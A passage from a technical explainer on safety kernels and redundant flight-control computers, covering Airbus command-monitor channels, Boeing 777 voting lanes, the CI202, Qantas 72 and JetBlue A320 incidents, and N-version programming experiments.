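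A kernel can monitor some other policies but cannot guarantee them. One reactor policy requires the reactor to respond when its control settings change. A kernel cannot make it respond, but it can detect the lack of response and shut the reactor down. Knight and Wika's kernel checks for four general signs of a failed device: the device reports a failure, it doesn't respond to a command, its regular "heartbeat" signal stops, or a measurement of its surroundings contradicts what it should be doing.

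The evidence for a general kernel is still weak. The same people derived the classes from these two machines and then found that both machines fitted them. A third machine, with policies written by somebody else, would have been a better test. Knight and Wika wrote only of a "strong possibility" that engineers could build a reusable kernel.

### A generated kernel among unreliable software

Knight planned to build a complete prototype of the surgical device on Unix, an ordinary operating system, without safety measures, and then move step by step toward a safety kernel running on bare hardware. But building the real system led Wika and Knight (1994) to conclude, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, that a safety kernel would generally have to coexist with a large amount of software that might be unreliable. Users wanted graphics and networks, and these relied on off-the-shelf software whose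 reliability nobody could vouch for.

A kernel that runs among such software is in a weaker position than one at the bottom of the machine. If an operating system beneath it corrupts its memory, the proof of its rules no longer applies. If the operating system stops giving it processor time, the kernel can neither refuse a bad command nor shut anything down. A power supply that shuts off without the kernel's regular permission protects against the loss of processor time, but only a separate memory or processor gives much protection against memory corruption.

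They also wanted to avoid writing a new kernel by hand for each machine. A designer describes the policies in a special-purpose specification language, and a translator turns the description into the kernel's source code. For the X-ray source, the description would give the device's name, minimum off time and dose limit, which the translator would insert into general rules it already contains. Wika demonstrated the method in his 1995 dissertation. Knight reported in *Safety Analysis* that the team had built a kernel this way, integrated it into the surgical device's software and found its performance excellent in tests.

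Generating the code gives programmers fewer chances to make mistakes. It also makes the policies easier to review, since a doctor or reactor engineer can read a list of limits more easily than a program. But the translator must then be correct too, unless engineers verify each generated kernel separately. A wrong limit in the description ends up in the kernel. If somebody typed 20 millimetres per second instead of 2.0, the kernel would allow the seed to move ten times too fast.

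### Testing the surgical device

*Testing a Safety-Critical Application*, by Knight, Cass and colleagues, describes how the team dealt with three problems in testing the device's control software. The X-ray equipment was not available for routine tests, a physician had to operate the system, and the correct result was often hard to know in advance. A test program generated realistic X-ray images, and a "pseudo-user" entered the commands a physician would give.

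The control software starts with the force that the surgeon wants on the seed and computes the currents for the six coils, which is a very complex calculation. The reverse calculation, from currents to force, is simple. A reversal check performs it on the computed currents and compares the result with the force requested. One of the safety policies requires such a check before every movement, with a tolerance of 5 degrees in direction. If the surgeon asks for 30 degrees and the computed currents would push the seed at 37, the movement must not start.

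The test program checked the imaging software in a similar way. It placed an imaginary seed at a known position, drew the X-ray images that the cameras would see and checked that the software found the seed at that position. These checks miss a wrong figure for the position of a coil or a camera if both directions of the calculation use it, because the results still agree.

Knight and colleagues accepted that they could not test every case of the whole program, but argued that they could test selected properties exhaustively if they first limited the specification. The software rounds the angles that set the direction of movement to a tenth of a degree. A direction takes two angles, one ranging over 360 degrees and the other over 180, so there are about 3,600 × 1,800 = 6.5 million directions. At a hundred tests a second, testing them all takes about 18 hours.

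Exhaustive testing works when a property depends on only a few inputs. If the property also depended on a thousand possible distances, testing it the same way would take about two years, and adding the position of the seed and the state of each coil would multiply the number of tests further. The method therefore suits the simple rules of a kernel better than the program around it.

### Later kernels and how far they got

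Researchers proposed several other forms of safety kernel after the Virginia work. *Formal Specification for Building Robust Real-time Microkernels* (Rodriguez, Fabre and Arlat) describes one that Burns and Wellings published in 1995. Applications define the safety conditions that must always hold, and designers refine these step by step into an Ada interface that offers safety services to critical programs. From that description, it seems to resemble the service type of kernel, which protects only applications that use it properly. *From Fault Injection to Mutant Injection* (Rodriguez-Navas, Graydon and Bate, 2012) proposes a way to verify safety kernels based on mutation testing, in which engineers plant small errors on purpose to see whether their tests catch them. The paper proposes planting the errors in the specification.

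The most complete later design came from KARYON, an EU-funded project on vehicles that exchange information by radio, which ran from October 2011 to December 2014. A car that learns by radio what the car ahead is doing can follow more closely than one that relies on its own sensors, but radio links fail. KARYON's safety kernel decides which of these two ways of driving is acceptable at any moment.

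Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino (2017), in *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, explain the mechanism. Designers give each function several levels of service and write rules for when each level is safe. One of their examples is a function that keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead:

F(level 2) → validity of sensor data > 70

The kernel permits level 2, which allows a shorter distance, only while the sensor data are good enough. Otherwise the function drops to level 1, which keeps a longer distance that designers have shown to be safe even with poorer data. The kernel also treats late data as a failure. It reads the rules from a configuration file when it starts, so engineers can change them without rewriting the kernel.

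Unlike Ammann's, this kernel chooses the mode in which the control software runs and does not examine every command to the brakes. Software that receives good data on time but brakes too late could still satisfy every rule of this kind. The safety argument also relies on level 1 always being available, so the trusted component includes that level's sensors and software as well as the kernel. A car that has been following closely also needs time to drop back when the level changes. Designers have to set the limits so that the rule fails while the car still has room to do so.

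Speed matters too, since a fault can go unnoticed until the kernel's next pass through the rules. Casimiro and colleagues timed the main part of a pass for up to 100 rules, each a single comparison. With 100 rules it took 6 milliseconds on a processor built from reconfigurable logic and at most 0.3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They estimated that the first could handle at most 1,000 rules in a system that has to react within 60 milliseconds, during which a car at 90 kilometres per hour travels 1.5 metres. The measured times are averages of 100 runs that varied very little, but their timing analysis requires the worst case.

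They also proposed a small hardware observer to monitor the kernel itself. It counts the messages the kernel receives and times each pass, without slowing the kernel down, and raises an alarm if the count or the time exceeds its limit. Some vehicles could then stop safely. The proposal does not guarantee that an adequate response exists in general, because a kernel that exceeds its design limits has done something its designers did not foresee.

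None of these kernels has a service record like that of the traffic lights' external unit. Ammann's was a specification with a sketch of the code, and the printed excerpt swaps the definitions of two types, so an Ada compiler would reject it. The Virginia kernel was part of the software of a working research device. KARYON's researchers built their kernel in hardware and software and, according to *A Kernel-based Architecture for Safe Cooperative Vehicular Functions*, used it in a demonstration with scaled-down vehicles. António Casimiro, the project's coordinator, said in *Safe, affordable technology opens the way to automated transport*, an interview published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, that the project had never expected its results to be mature enough for immediate use in a product. He was then talking to car companies about developing the technology further. In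 the 2017 paper, he and his colleagues were still testing the kernel on a development board and the Raspberry Pi.

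## How a command channel and a monitor channel work together

An aircraft in flight needs a continuous supply of good elevator orders, and a safety kernel can only block bad ones. Airbus flight control computers therefore calculate every order twice. The command channel drives the control surface, while the monitor channel does its own calculation and compares the two results. If they differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself from the surface and another computer takes over.

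### One elevator order

In a simple example of how the channels interact, both use the control law u = K (r − y), which multiplies the gap between the requested and measured load factors by a gain K of 5 degrees of elevator per g. The pilot again asks for 1.2 g. The command channel reads 1.000 g from the sensors and calculates an order of 1.00 degree. The monitor channel runs slightly out of step, reads 0.994 g and calculates 1.03 degrees.

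The command channel sends its order to the servo valve, which meters hydraulic fluid into the actuator, and the elevator starts to move. The monitor channel, which does not drive this valve, calculates where the surface should be and compares that with where it is, as Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*. The channels also continuously compare selected variables with each other, and where necessary each has its own sensors for these checks.

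The results of the two channels never match exactly because of inaccurate sensors, small errors in mechanical adjustment and differences in timing. The computer therefore tolerates any difference below a threshold, and it disconnects only if a larger one lasts for a set confirmation time. Engineers must make both values large enough to avoid needless disconnections and small enough for the aircraft to withstand the errors that get through.

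Suppose the threshold is 0.5 degrees, the channels calculate 40 times a second, and a difference must last three passes to count as a failure. A hardware fault reverses the sign of K in the command channel. The command channel's order becomes −1.00 degree while the monitor's stays at about 1.03, a difference of 2.03 degrees. After three passes, or 75 milliseconds, the computer confirms the failure. By then the elevator has moved the wrong way by about two degrees at most.

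Checking the surface's position catches faults that comparing the calculations cannot. If the servo valve jams open, both channels still calculate 1 degree while the elevator runs toward the end of its travel. At an illustrative speed of 30 degrees per second, it would move 2.25 degrees during the confirmation time. On the elevators, Airbus also fits sensors to the valve's spool, the sliding part that directs the fluid. These give an earlier warning because the spool moves before the surface does.

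### Passivation and handover

Once a channel confirms a failure, it opens relays that disconnect the computer's outputs from the rest of the aircraft. The monitor channel also switches off the actuator's solenoid valve, which puts the actuator into standby. Engineers call this passivation.

Either channel can disconnect the computer. The computer has only two results to compare and cannot tell which one is wrong, so a fault in the monitor channel also takes a healthy command channel out of service. If the channels agree but the surface does not follow their order, the fault is in the actuator, and the computer can deactivate that actuator without shutting itself down.

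Each elevator has two actuators side by side. Normally one moves the surface while the other is in damping mode, following the movement but resisting rapid motion. Damping prevents flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy the surface. After a passivation, the standby computer activates the second actuator.

Each computer continuously transmits a signal that it is healthy, and the signal stops when the computer's outputs do. The signal also stops if the computer loses all power, so a standby computer can detect either failure without a message announcing it. Traverse and colleagues call the standby computers "hot spares". Both channels of each spare are already running, and one spare takes control almost instantly, with little or no jerk on the surface.

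Passivation turns a fault of commission, a wrong movement of the elevator, into a fault of omission, because the failed computer no longer moves the elevator. The standby computer then takes over.

*Maintaining Consistency Among Distributed Control Nodes* (Forsberg, Nadjm-Tehrani and colleagues) studies a new layout for the Swedish Gripen fighter, with one computer at each of its seven primary control surfaces. A monitoring function in each computer sends an "alive" signal as long as it finds no permanent fault. If the signal stops, the surface swings free and lines up with the airflow, and the other six computers must switch to control laws that compensate in the same cycle. The Gripen can land safely with one surface in this state, so no other computer needs to take over that surface.

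### Keeping the channels apart

The check is useful only if one fault cannot disable both channels. Each channel has its own processor, memory, input and output circuits, power supply, software and watchdog, a timer that runs out if the program stalls and stops resetting it. A bulkhead inside the box separates their electronics. Briere and colleagues say that the channels can be considered two independent computers, placed side by side only to make maintenance easier. For the main computers of the A380, Airbus split the channels into two separate units, mainly in the hope that airlines would need fewer spares.

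Outside the computers' housings, the monitoring wires run separately from the control wires. The computers sit in three different places, and their links to the actuators run variously under the floor, overhead and through the cargo compartment. A spilled drink or debris from a burst engine can then destroy some of the equipment without destroying all of it.

The separation has limits because the hardware in the two channels has basically the same design, so a design error in the processor chip would be present in both. Because the software differs, such an error is less likely to affect both calculations in the same way at the same moment. The evidence is mixed on how far different software can be relied on to fail differently.

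### Failures that stay hidden

A monitor channel can fail without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. If the fault only prevents the monitor from blocking wrong commands, the aircraft flies normally until the command channel also fails and sends one, and then nothing stops it. US and European rules do not allow a single failure combined with a latent one to cause a catastrophe, unless very strict maintenance requirements apply to the latent failure.

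The remedy is to look for such failures regularly. Suppose the command channel fails dangerously at a rate of λ₁ per flight hour, the monitor channel fails silently at a rate of λ₂, and a test finds every silent failure after T hours. A silent failure lasts T/2 hours on average before the next test, so the rate at which the command channel fails with nothing to check it is about:

λ₁ × λ₂ × T/2

If both rates are 10⁻⁵ and the test runs every 10 flight hours, the result is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, below the regulators' limit of 10⁻⁹. With a test every 1,000 hours it is 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the limit. The formula assumes that the channels fail independently and that the test misses nothing, so real figures would be higher.

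Airbus computers test themselves and the equipment connected to them each time the aircraft powers up, which is at least once a day. A fault in a standby computer could go unnoticed until the aircraft needs that computer. Airbus therefore keeps standby computers powered to reveal such faults, and it divides the work so that every computer is always controlling something. Traverse and colleagues say that the company prefers continuous checks in flight to tests during scheduled maintenance, though a check that reports too much burdens the airline.

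### Why a second pair is not enough

Two identical command-monitor computers protect well against broken hardware but poorly against design errors. If both channels of a computer run the same program on the same type of processor, a design error produces the same wrong result in both, and the comparison finds nothing. *Digital fail operational automatic flight control system utilising redundant dissimilar data processing* (1986), a patent application for an autopilot that the American company Sperry first filed in 1984, explains this problem.

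Giving the channels different processors and programs solves that problem, but a single design error can then shut down every computer. Suppose an aircraft carries two computers, each with one channel of type A and one of type B. An error in the design of A makes A and B disagree, so the first computer shuts down. The second computer contains the same A, so it shuts down too and provides no backup.

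Sperry's solution is to add a third processor type, C. One computer checks A against B and C, and the other checks B against A and C. If the processor being checked (A in the first computer, B in the second) disagrees with only one of the other two, the computer drops that one and continues. If it disagrees with both, the computer shuts down.

| Design error in | First computer (A against B and C) | Second computer (B against A and C) |
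|---|---|---|
| A | shuts down | drops A and continues |
| B | drops B and continues | shuts down |
| C | drops C and continues | drops C and continues |

After any one design error, at least one computer still works and has two different processors to compare. A further failure in that computer makes it shut down without moving the controls.

### The Airbus layouts

Airbus dealt with the same problem by using two different kinds of computer. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around Motorola's 68010 processor. SFENA and Aérospatiale built the SECs around Intel's 80186, using a different functional specification. Two further computers control the rudder.

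The ELACs and SECs each have different software in their command and monitor channels, so the aircraft carries four software packages. Briere and colleagues explain that using different software in the two channels reduces the risk that one error will drive a surface the wrong way, while using different software in the ELACs and SECs reduces the risk that one error will shut down every computer. If the ELACs' command software contains a design error, the monitor channels may shut down both ELACs, but the SECs should keep working.

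The A330 and A340 have three primary computers and two secondary ones. A tool generates the primary computers' code from the specification, using one code translator for the command channel and another for the monitor channel, while programmers wrote the secondary computers' code by hand. Yeh (2016), in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*, a set of slides by a Boeing engineer, lists the processors and programming languages:

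| Aircraft | Main computers | Second type | Languages (command / monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 | 2 ELACs, Motorola 68010 | 3 SECs, Intel 80186 | not listed |
| A330/A340 | 3 primary, Intel 80386 | 2 secondary, Intel 80286 | primary: assembler / PL/M; secondary: assembler / Pascal |

The second type of computer is also simpler. It has fewer functions and less demanding requirements for passenger comfort, and Traverse and colleagues consider it more robust for that reason. On the earlier aircraft, the first type has the more sophisticated control laws, which use the aircraft's measured response. The second type has only direct laws, which move the surface in proportion to the stick. A crew that has lost the main computers therefore has more to do, but relies on less complicated software.

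On the A340-600, control of pitch passes from one computer to another in a set order. The aircraft uses two primary computers for pitch, PRIM1 and PRIM2, and two secondary computers, SEC1 and SEC2. It has three separate hydraulic systems, called green, blue and yellow. Normally PRIM1 controls both elevators through actuators on the green system and moves the horizontal stabiliser with electric motor 1. If PRIM1 or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over, using the blue system for the left elevator, the yellow system for the right one and motor 2 for the stabiliser. PRIM2 can hand over to SEC1, and one SEC can hand over to the other, depending on how many surfaces each can still move.

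Because the hydraulic supply and the motor change along with the computer, the replacement doesn't depend on the equipment that may have caused the failure. Any one of the four computers can control the aircraft. Three would have met the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that an airline could take off with one out of order.

### Three lanes in the Boeing 777

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, has three primary flight computers, each containing three processing units called lanes. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability* (Yeh, 1996), a patent application written for Boeing, describes the design. Each lane has its own power supply, processor and connection to the aircraft's data buses, the shared lines that carry messages between units. All three lanes calculate, but only the command lane may transmit.

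The lanes use different processors, and Yeh gives the AMD 29050, Motorola 68040 and Intel 80486 as examples. Bartley, another Boeing engineer, calls the nine lanes identical in the handbook chapter *Boeing B-777* (2001), presumably referring to their function.

With three results to compare, a computer can usually identify which one is wrong. If the lanes calculate elevator orders of 1.0, 1.0 and −1.0 degrees, the two that match mark the third lane as failed, and the computer continues with the others. An Airbus computer with the same fault would shut down completely. A single faulty processor therefore disables two of the ten channels in the A320's five main computers, but only one of the 777's nine lanes.

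The three computers also check each other. Before transmitting, each compares its order with those from the other two and sends the middle value. If the computers calculate 1.0, 1.1 and −4.0 degrees, all three send 1.0. The orders go to four units called actuator control electronics, which turn them into analogue signals for the actuators. These units can also stop using the computers' orders, in what Boeing calls direct mode.

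Most of Yeh's patent application concerns a related problem, which is how to identify a faulty unit among the many that share the data buses. The procedure has several stages:

1. Each lane counts the corrupted messages it receives from a unit and marks the unit as suspect if there are too many.
2. If at least two of the three lanes mark it, the computer as a whole treats the unit as suspect and reports this to the other computers.
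3. Each lane ignores reports from any computer that was itself faulty when it sent them.
4. A counter goes up each time the suspicion recurs and down each time it doesn't, so that a brief disturbance has no lasting effect.
5. If the suspicion persists in at least two of the three computers, they declare the unit faulty.

Yeh requires the probability of system failure to be less than 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a tenth of the regulators' limit. This covers both loss of control and unwanted movement, so a system that shut down at every possible fault would not meet the requirement, because it would lose control too often.

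The 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two of its nine lanes out of order, if they are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer out of order. Like an Airbus computer, a computer with two working lanes can detect a fault when the lanes disagree but cannot tell which lane is at fault. Boeing (2018) applied for a patent on managing a three-lane controller after one lane has failed.

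Three different processors in every computer are also expensive. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005), another patent application, gives this as the reason for a cheaper design with two different lanes in each computer. The design is close to the Airbus arrangement, except that the final check on each computer is in a separate box. The actuator control electronics, which also have two lanes each, compare the outputs of each computer's lanes and can shut out a computer whose lanes keep disagreeing.

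### Independence in place of smallness

Ammann's traffic-light kernel needs a few stored values and simple comparisons. An Airbus monitor channel has to calculate the elevator order, so it needs its own control law and code to process sensor readings and handle failed sensors. The monitor is about as complex as the channel it checks, so nobody can verify it as completely as a small kernel.

The extra complexity lets the monitor channel catch errors that a fixed limit would miss, such as an order of one degree nose-down when the pilot has asked for nose-up. The monitor can also catch omissions. If the command channel stalls, its last order stays the same while the monitor's calculation changes with the flight, and the difference soon exceeds the threshold.

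Engineers still have to verify the program when a monitor checks it. Sperry hoped to avoid this work. It argued in its application that analysing digital flight computers to the standard the regulations required was becoming almost impossible, and that processors which differ from and check each other did not need that analysis. Airbus, however, develops the software of its flight control computers to the most demanding level of the aviation guidelines, and Briere and colleagues describe the use of different software as an additional precaution that does not reduce the effort.

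The guarantee also differs from a kernel's. A proof about a kernel shows that the safety predicate holds after every possible sequence of calls. The monitor channel has no such predicate. It guarantees that one faulty channel cannot keep a surface in the wrong position for longer than the confirmation time, provided the other channel is working and is not making the same mistake. Either channel may fail, so neither is trusted on its own. The safety argument relies on their independence and on the relays and valves that disconnect the computer.

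The command-monitor design also relies on the aircraft's other computers. A kernel can keep working after it refuses a bad call, but each passivation leaves the aircraft with one computer fewer until the crew can reset the failed one or mechanics can replace it. If every computer on an A320 shut down, the pilots would still have mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser. According to slides by Traverse (2003), this last back-up is meant to keep the aircraft flying safely while the crew restart the computers or restore electrical power. Airbus designs its aircraft so that needing the back-up is extremely improbable, and it does not count on the back-up when demonstrating to regulators that the aircraft is safe.

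## When the two channels disagree wrongly, and when they agree on an error

A command-monitor computer's protection depends on one comparison between the orders from its two channels. If the orders differ for a harmless reason, the comparison can shut down a working computer. If both channels make the same mistake, the orders match and the wrong order reaches the control surface. Both failures have happened on airliners in service.

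### Setting the threshold

Let u₁ be the order from the command channel and u₂ the order from the monitor channel. The computer disconnects itself when

|u₁ − u₂| > θ, without interruption, for a time T

where θ is the threshold and T is the confirmation time. Healthy channels can differ simply because they take their readings at different moments. If the order is changing at v degrees per second and one channel runs δ seconds behind the other, the gap between them is

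|u₁ − u₂| = v × δ

If the order moves at 30 degrees per second and the channels are 40 milliseconds apart, their values differ by 30 × 0.040 = 1.2 degrees with nothing broken. The gap lasts as long as the movement, which is half a second if the order travels 15 degrees. The elevator computer in the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.5 degrees and a confirmation time of 75 milliseconds, would shut itself down during this manoeuvre.

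Engineers can prevent that by raising either number, but doing so has a drawback. The table shows the results of three illustrative settings for the healthy movement and for two faults. In the first fault, the command channel's order is wrong by a constant 1.4 degrees. In the second, the command channel's order runs away at 30 degrees per second while the monitor's order stays still.

| Threshold θ | Confirmation time T | Healthy fast movement | Constant error of 1.4° | Runaway order at cut-off |
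|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.075 s | false alarm | caught | 2.75° |
| 1.5° | 0.075 s | no alarm | missed | 3.75° |
| 0.5° | 0.6 s | no alarm | caught after 0.6 s | 18.5° |

The figures in the last column are θ + 30T, because the runaway order must cross the threshold and then continues for the whole confirmation time. A wider threshold lets a moderate error persist for the rest of the flight, and a longer confirmation time gives a violent fault more time to do damage.

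Shortening the lag avoids both problems. If the channels are only 10 milliseconds apart, the gap between them when both are healthy shrinks to 0.3 degrees, and the first setting works. But they then need a common clock or some exchange of timing signals, and a fault in either could disturb both channels.

Confirmation works much better against random noise than against lag. Suppose a computer makes 40 passes a second, and noise pushes the difference over the threshold on one pass in a thousand. If the computer reacted to a single pass, it would shut down after about 25 seconds. If it waits for three such passes in a row, and the noise on each pass is independent of the last, it shuts down about once in 7,000 hours. Lag behind a moving order keeps the difference above the threshold on every pass until the movement ends.

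Briere and colleagues explain that when Airbus engineers set the two values, they work out how undetected errors would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure. The engineers also have to foresee the largest lag and the fastest order that can occur together.

### Three computers lost in one landing

On 14 June 2020 a China Airlines Airbus A330, flight CI202 from Shanghai, landed at Songshan airport in Taipei with 87 people on board. During touchdown all three primary flight control computers shut down at almost the same time. The aircraft lost three systems that help it stop: the automatic brakes, the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers, which rise from the wings to reduce lift. The runway was wet, FlightGlobal reported, and the crew applied maximum braking by hand. The aircraft stopped about 30 feet (nine metres) before the end of the runway. It was undamaged and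 nobody was hurt.

The Taiwanese investigators' findings, which Aviation Safety Network reproduces, trace the shutdowns to the check on the rudder order. It tripped in all three computers when it should not have:

1. At touchdown the computers change from the lateral control law for flight to the one for the ground.
2. The two channels of the first primary computer were far out of step at that moment, and a pilot was moving the rudder pedals.
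3. The channels' rudder orders differed by more than the threshold, and the first computer shut down.
4. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third. Their channels were also far out of step, and they shut down too.

Switching from the flight law to the ground law can itself widen the gap between the channels, because one channel may briefly keep applying the flight law after the other has switched.

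Handing control to another computer works when the fault is inside the first one. At Taipei the failure came from the conditions during the landing. The replacement computers took over during the same touchdown, with the same pedal movement, and compared their channels in the same way. Only the lag could have differed from one computer to another, and it happened to be high in all three.

An invented example shows how such a coincidence can escape testing. If each computer's channels were badly out of step on one landing in a hundred, independently of the other computers, all three would be out of step on one landing in a million. Four flight-test aircraft would probably never encounter this, but a large fleet eventually makes a million landings. A pedal movement at the wrong moment would then be enough to cause the incident, and pilots often use the pedals when landing in a crosswind.

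The A330 also carries two secondary computers of a different type, but a dissimilar backup protects only the functions it duplicates, and these computers did not keep the spoilers, reversers and automatic brakes available.

### Agreeing on the input

Soon after the investigators published their report, *A real-world Byzantine failure* (Daniels, 2021) compared the incident to the Byzantine Generals problem, a well-known problem in computer science that Leslie Lamport described in 1982. Several generals surround a city and must all attack or all retreat, but they can communicate only by messenger, and a traitor among them sends "attack" to some and "retreat" to others. If each loyal general acts on what he has heard, the army splits. Similarly, the two channels of a computer on the A330 acted on different values of the same quantity, although nothing on the aircraft was deliberately sending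 false values.

In Lamport's solution, the generals tell each other what they have heard before they decide, so all the loyal ones decide from the same set of messages. A computer's channels could do the same with their pedal readings. Suppose the command channel reads 10.0 and the monitor channel reads 11.2 40 milliseconds later. If they exchange readings and both use the average, 10.6, their rudder orders agree however fast the pedal is moving. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that Lamport's solution would have avoided the incident.

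Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, writes that guaranteeing the resolution of Byzantine failures takes a great deal of computation, although some network designs make the failures less likely. With ordinary messages, tolerating one Byzantine fault also requires at least four participants, so two channels can settle a difference in timing but cannot always deal with a faulty sender.

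Sharing readings also makes the channels less independent. If a broken sensor gives one channel a reading of 50 when the true value is 10, both channels calculate from an average of 30 and agree on a wrong order. They must therefore compare the readings before averaging them, which again requires a threshold. But a disagreement over one reading need not shut down the whole computer. The channels could briefly keep using the last good value until the readings match again. The A330's computers already had a similar rule for another measurement, and it failed in 2008.

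### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, and 12 of the injured were seriously hurt. The captain pulled back on his side-stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It descended 690 feet in 23 seconds before returning to its cruising altitude. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

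*In-flight upset*, the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found that the flight control computers had commanded the nose down in response to false values of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air (ATSB, 2011). A wing stalls if that angle becomes too large, and Airbus's control laws include a protection against this.

Three separate units measure the angle of attack and send it to the computers. One of them began sending brief false values, or spikes, two minutes before the first upset. It probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another, and it sent the resulting air data to the other systems as valid. The other two units worked normally throughout.

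The computers had a rule for this. As long as the three values agreed, they used the average of units 1 and 2. If unit 1 or unit 2 departed significantly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The rule dealt very well with a single spike, but not with spikes 1.2 seconds apart. In simplified form, with a true angle of 2 degrees and illustrative spikes of 50, the failure looks like this:

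| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the spike | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (average of units 1 and 2) |
| 0 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2° (stored) |
| 0.6 s | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (stored) |
| 1.2 s | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |

The second spike arrives just as the computers return to the average, and they respond as if an aircraft in level cruise were about to stall. Taking the middle of the three values, as the Boeing 777's computers do with their orders, would have given 2 degrees throughout.

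Comparing two channels offers little protection against an error they share. The A330's two code translators guard against translation errors, but both start from the same specification, so a flawed rule in the specification passes through both. After the first upset, the crew found fault messages for two of the three primary computers, so some internal checks had probably tripped, but the aircraft had already pitched down.

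Airbus used peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests when it developed the system in 1991 and 1992, but none of them revealed the flaw. The ATSB found that these processes had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit. The unit's self-tests also missed the error because none of them looked for this type. The unit's manufacturer had not foreseen the failure, which is known to have occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation.

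The investigators found no evidence that the rule had caused any other upset in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. One event in 28 million hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 36 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, though a single event is a poor basis for a rate. However, the ATSB judged that the flaw was very unlikely to have caused a worse outcome than it did on this flight. That put it in the less severe "hazardous" class, where the rate was acceptable, but Airbus still redesigned the rule.

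### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Using different programmers for the two channels would not have corrected a flaw in the specification. It might still protect against programming mistakes, if different people make different ones. N-version programming extends this idea to several teams, who each write a program to the same specification. All the versions run together, and the system takes the majority result.

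If programs A and B fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same input is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If two programs fail independently, and each fails on one input in 10,000, they will fail together on one in 100 million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version had to pass an acceptance test of 200 typical inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million inputs chosen to imitate real use.

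The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input much more often than independence predicts. If each of the 27 versions failed independently on one input in 10,000, their 351 pairs would produce about 3.5 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the real counts with such a prediction and rejected independence by a statistical test.

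The programmers do not need to copy from each other for this to happen. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, that each program has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on an easy one. Every program then fails on one input in 10,000, as before. But two programs fail together on

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

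of all inputs, a hundred times as often as the independent calculation predicts. With three programs and a majority vote, at least two fail on about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of inputs. That is about 33 times better than one program alone, where independence would promise more than 3,000 times.

*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) concludes that extra versions improve reliability, but by far too little to justify their cost compared with other kinds of fault tolerance. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults that make versions fail together. Interest in the approach has returned because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification.

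Knight and Leveson answered critics of the experiment in 1990. Its results do not transfer directly to an airliner, because the programmers were students and 200 test inputs are few. A program that fails on one input in a thousand passes all 200 about 82 per cent of the time. Flight control programs are checked far more thoroughly, which should remove many of the mistakes that the students left in. The mistakes that survive are not obviously less alike, though, since they may well be the ones that everybody finds hard to see.

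Joint failures also matter less to a command-monitor pair than to a vote. If both channels are wrong, the computer still disconnects unless their orders agree to within the threshold. The experiment is therefore evidence against multiplying the failure rates of two channels to get a figure such as 10⁻⁹, but it does not show that a second program is useless.

### The A320 pitch-down of 30 October 2025

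JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down without a command from the crew. It lost only about 100 feet, but the movement slightly injured 18 passengers and four flight attendants, and the crew diverted to Tampa. This account is from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as republished on the independent site NTSB Reports.

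AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* summarizes the early evidence. The NTSB's first notice described an uncontrolled descent of four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, probably during a changeover between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The autopilot stayed on throughout. JetBlue told the FAA that the second ELAC had caused the event, and it replaced that computer.

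On 28 November Airbus warned airlines that ELACs running software version L104 were vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The same day EASA, the European aviation regulator, ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight. It allowed each aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The FAA issued its own emergency order. The remedy was to go back to the previous version, L103+.

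*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software can affect the outcome of a transient hardware fault, in which a high-energy particle flips one bit of stored data. Airliners typically use memory that corrects such errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy, since one particle corrupts the data of only one channel, but software can provide a second defence.

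Daniels describes an example from the Airbus A380's landing gear, for which he helped write the software. The programmers kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. With eight bits, the number 20 would look like this:

- first copy: 00010100
- second copy: 00010100
- inverted copy: 11101011

If a particle changes the first copy to 00000100, which is 4, the second copy and the re-inverted third still both give 20, so the program restores the first copy to 20.

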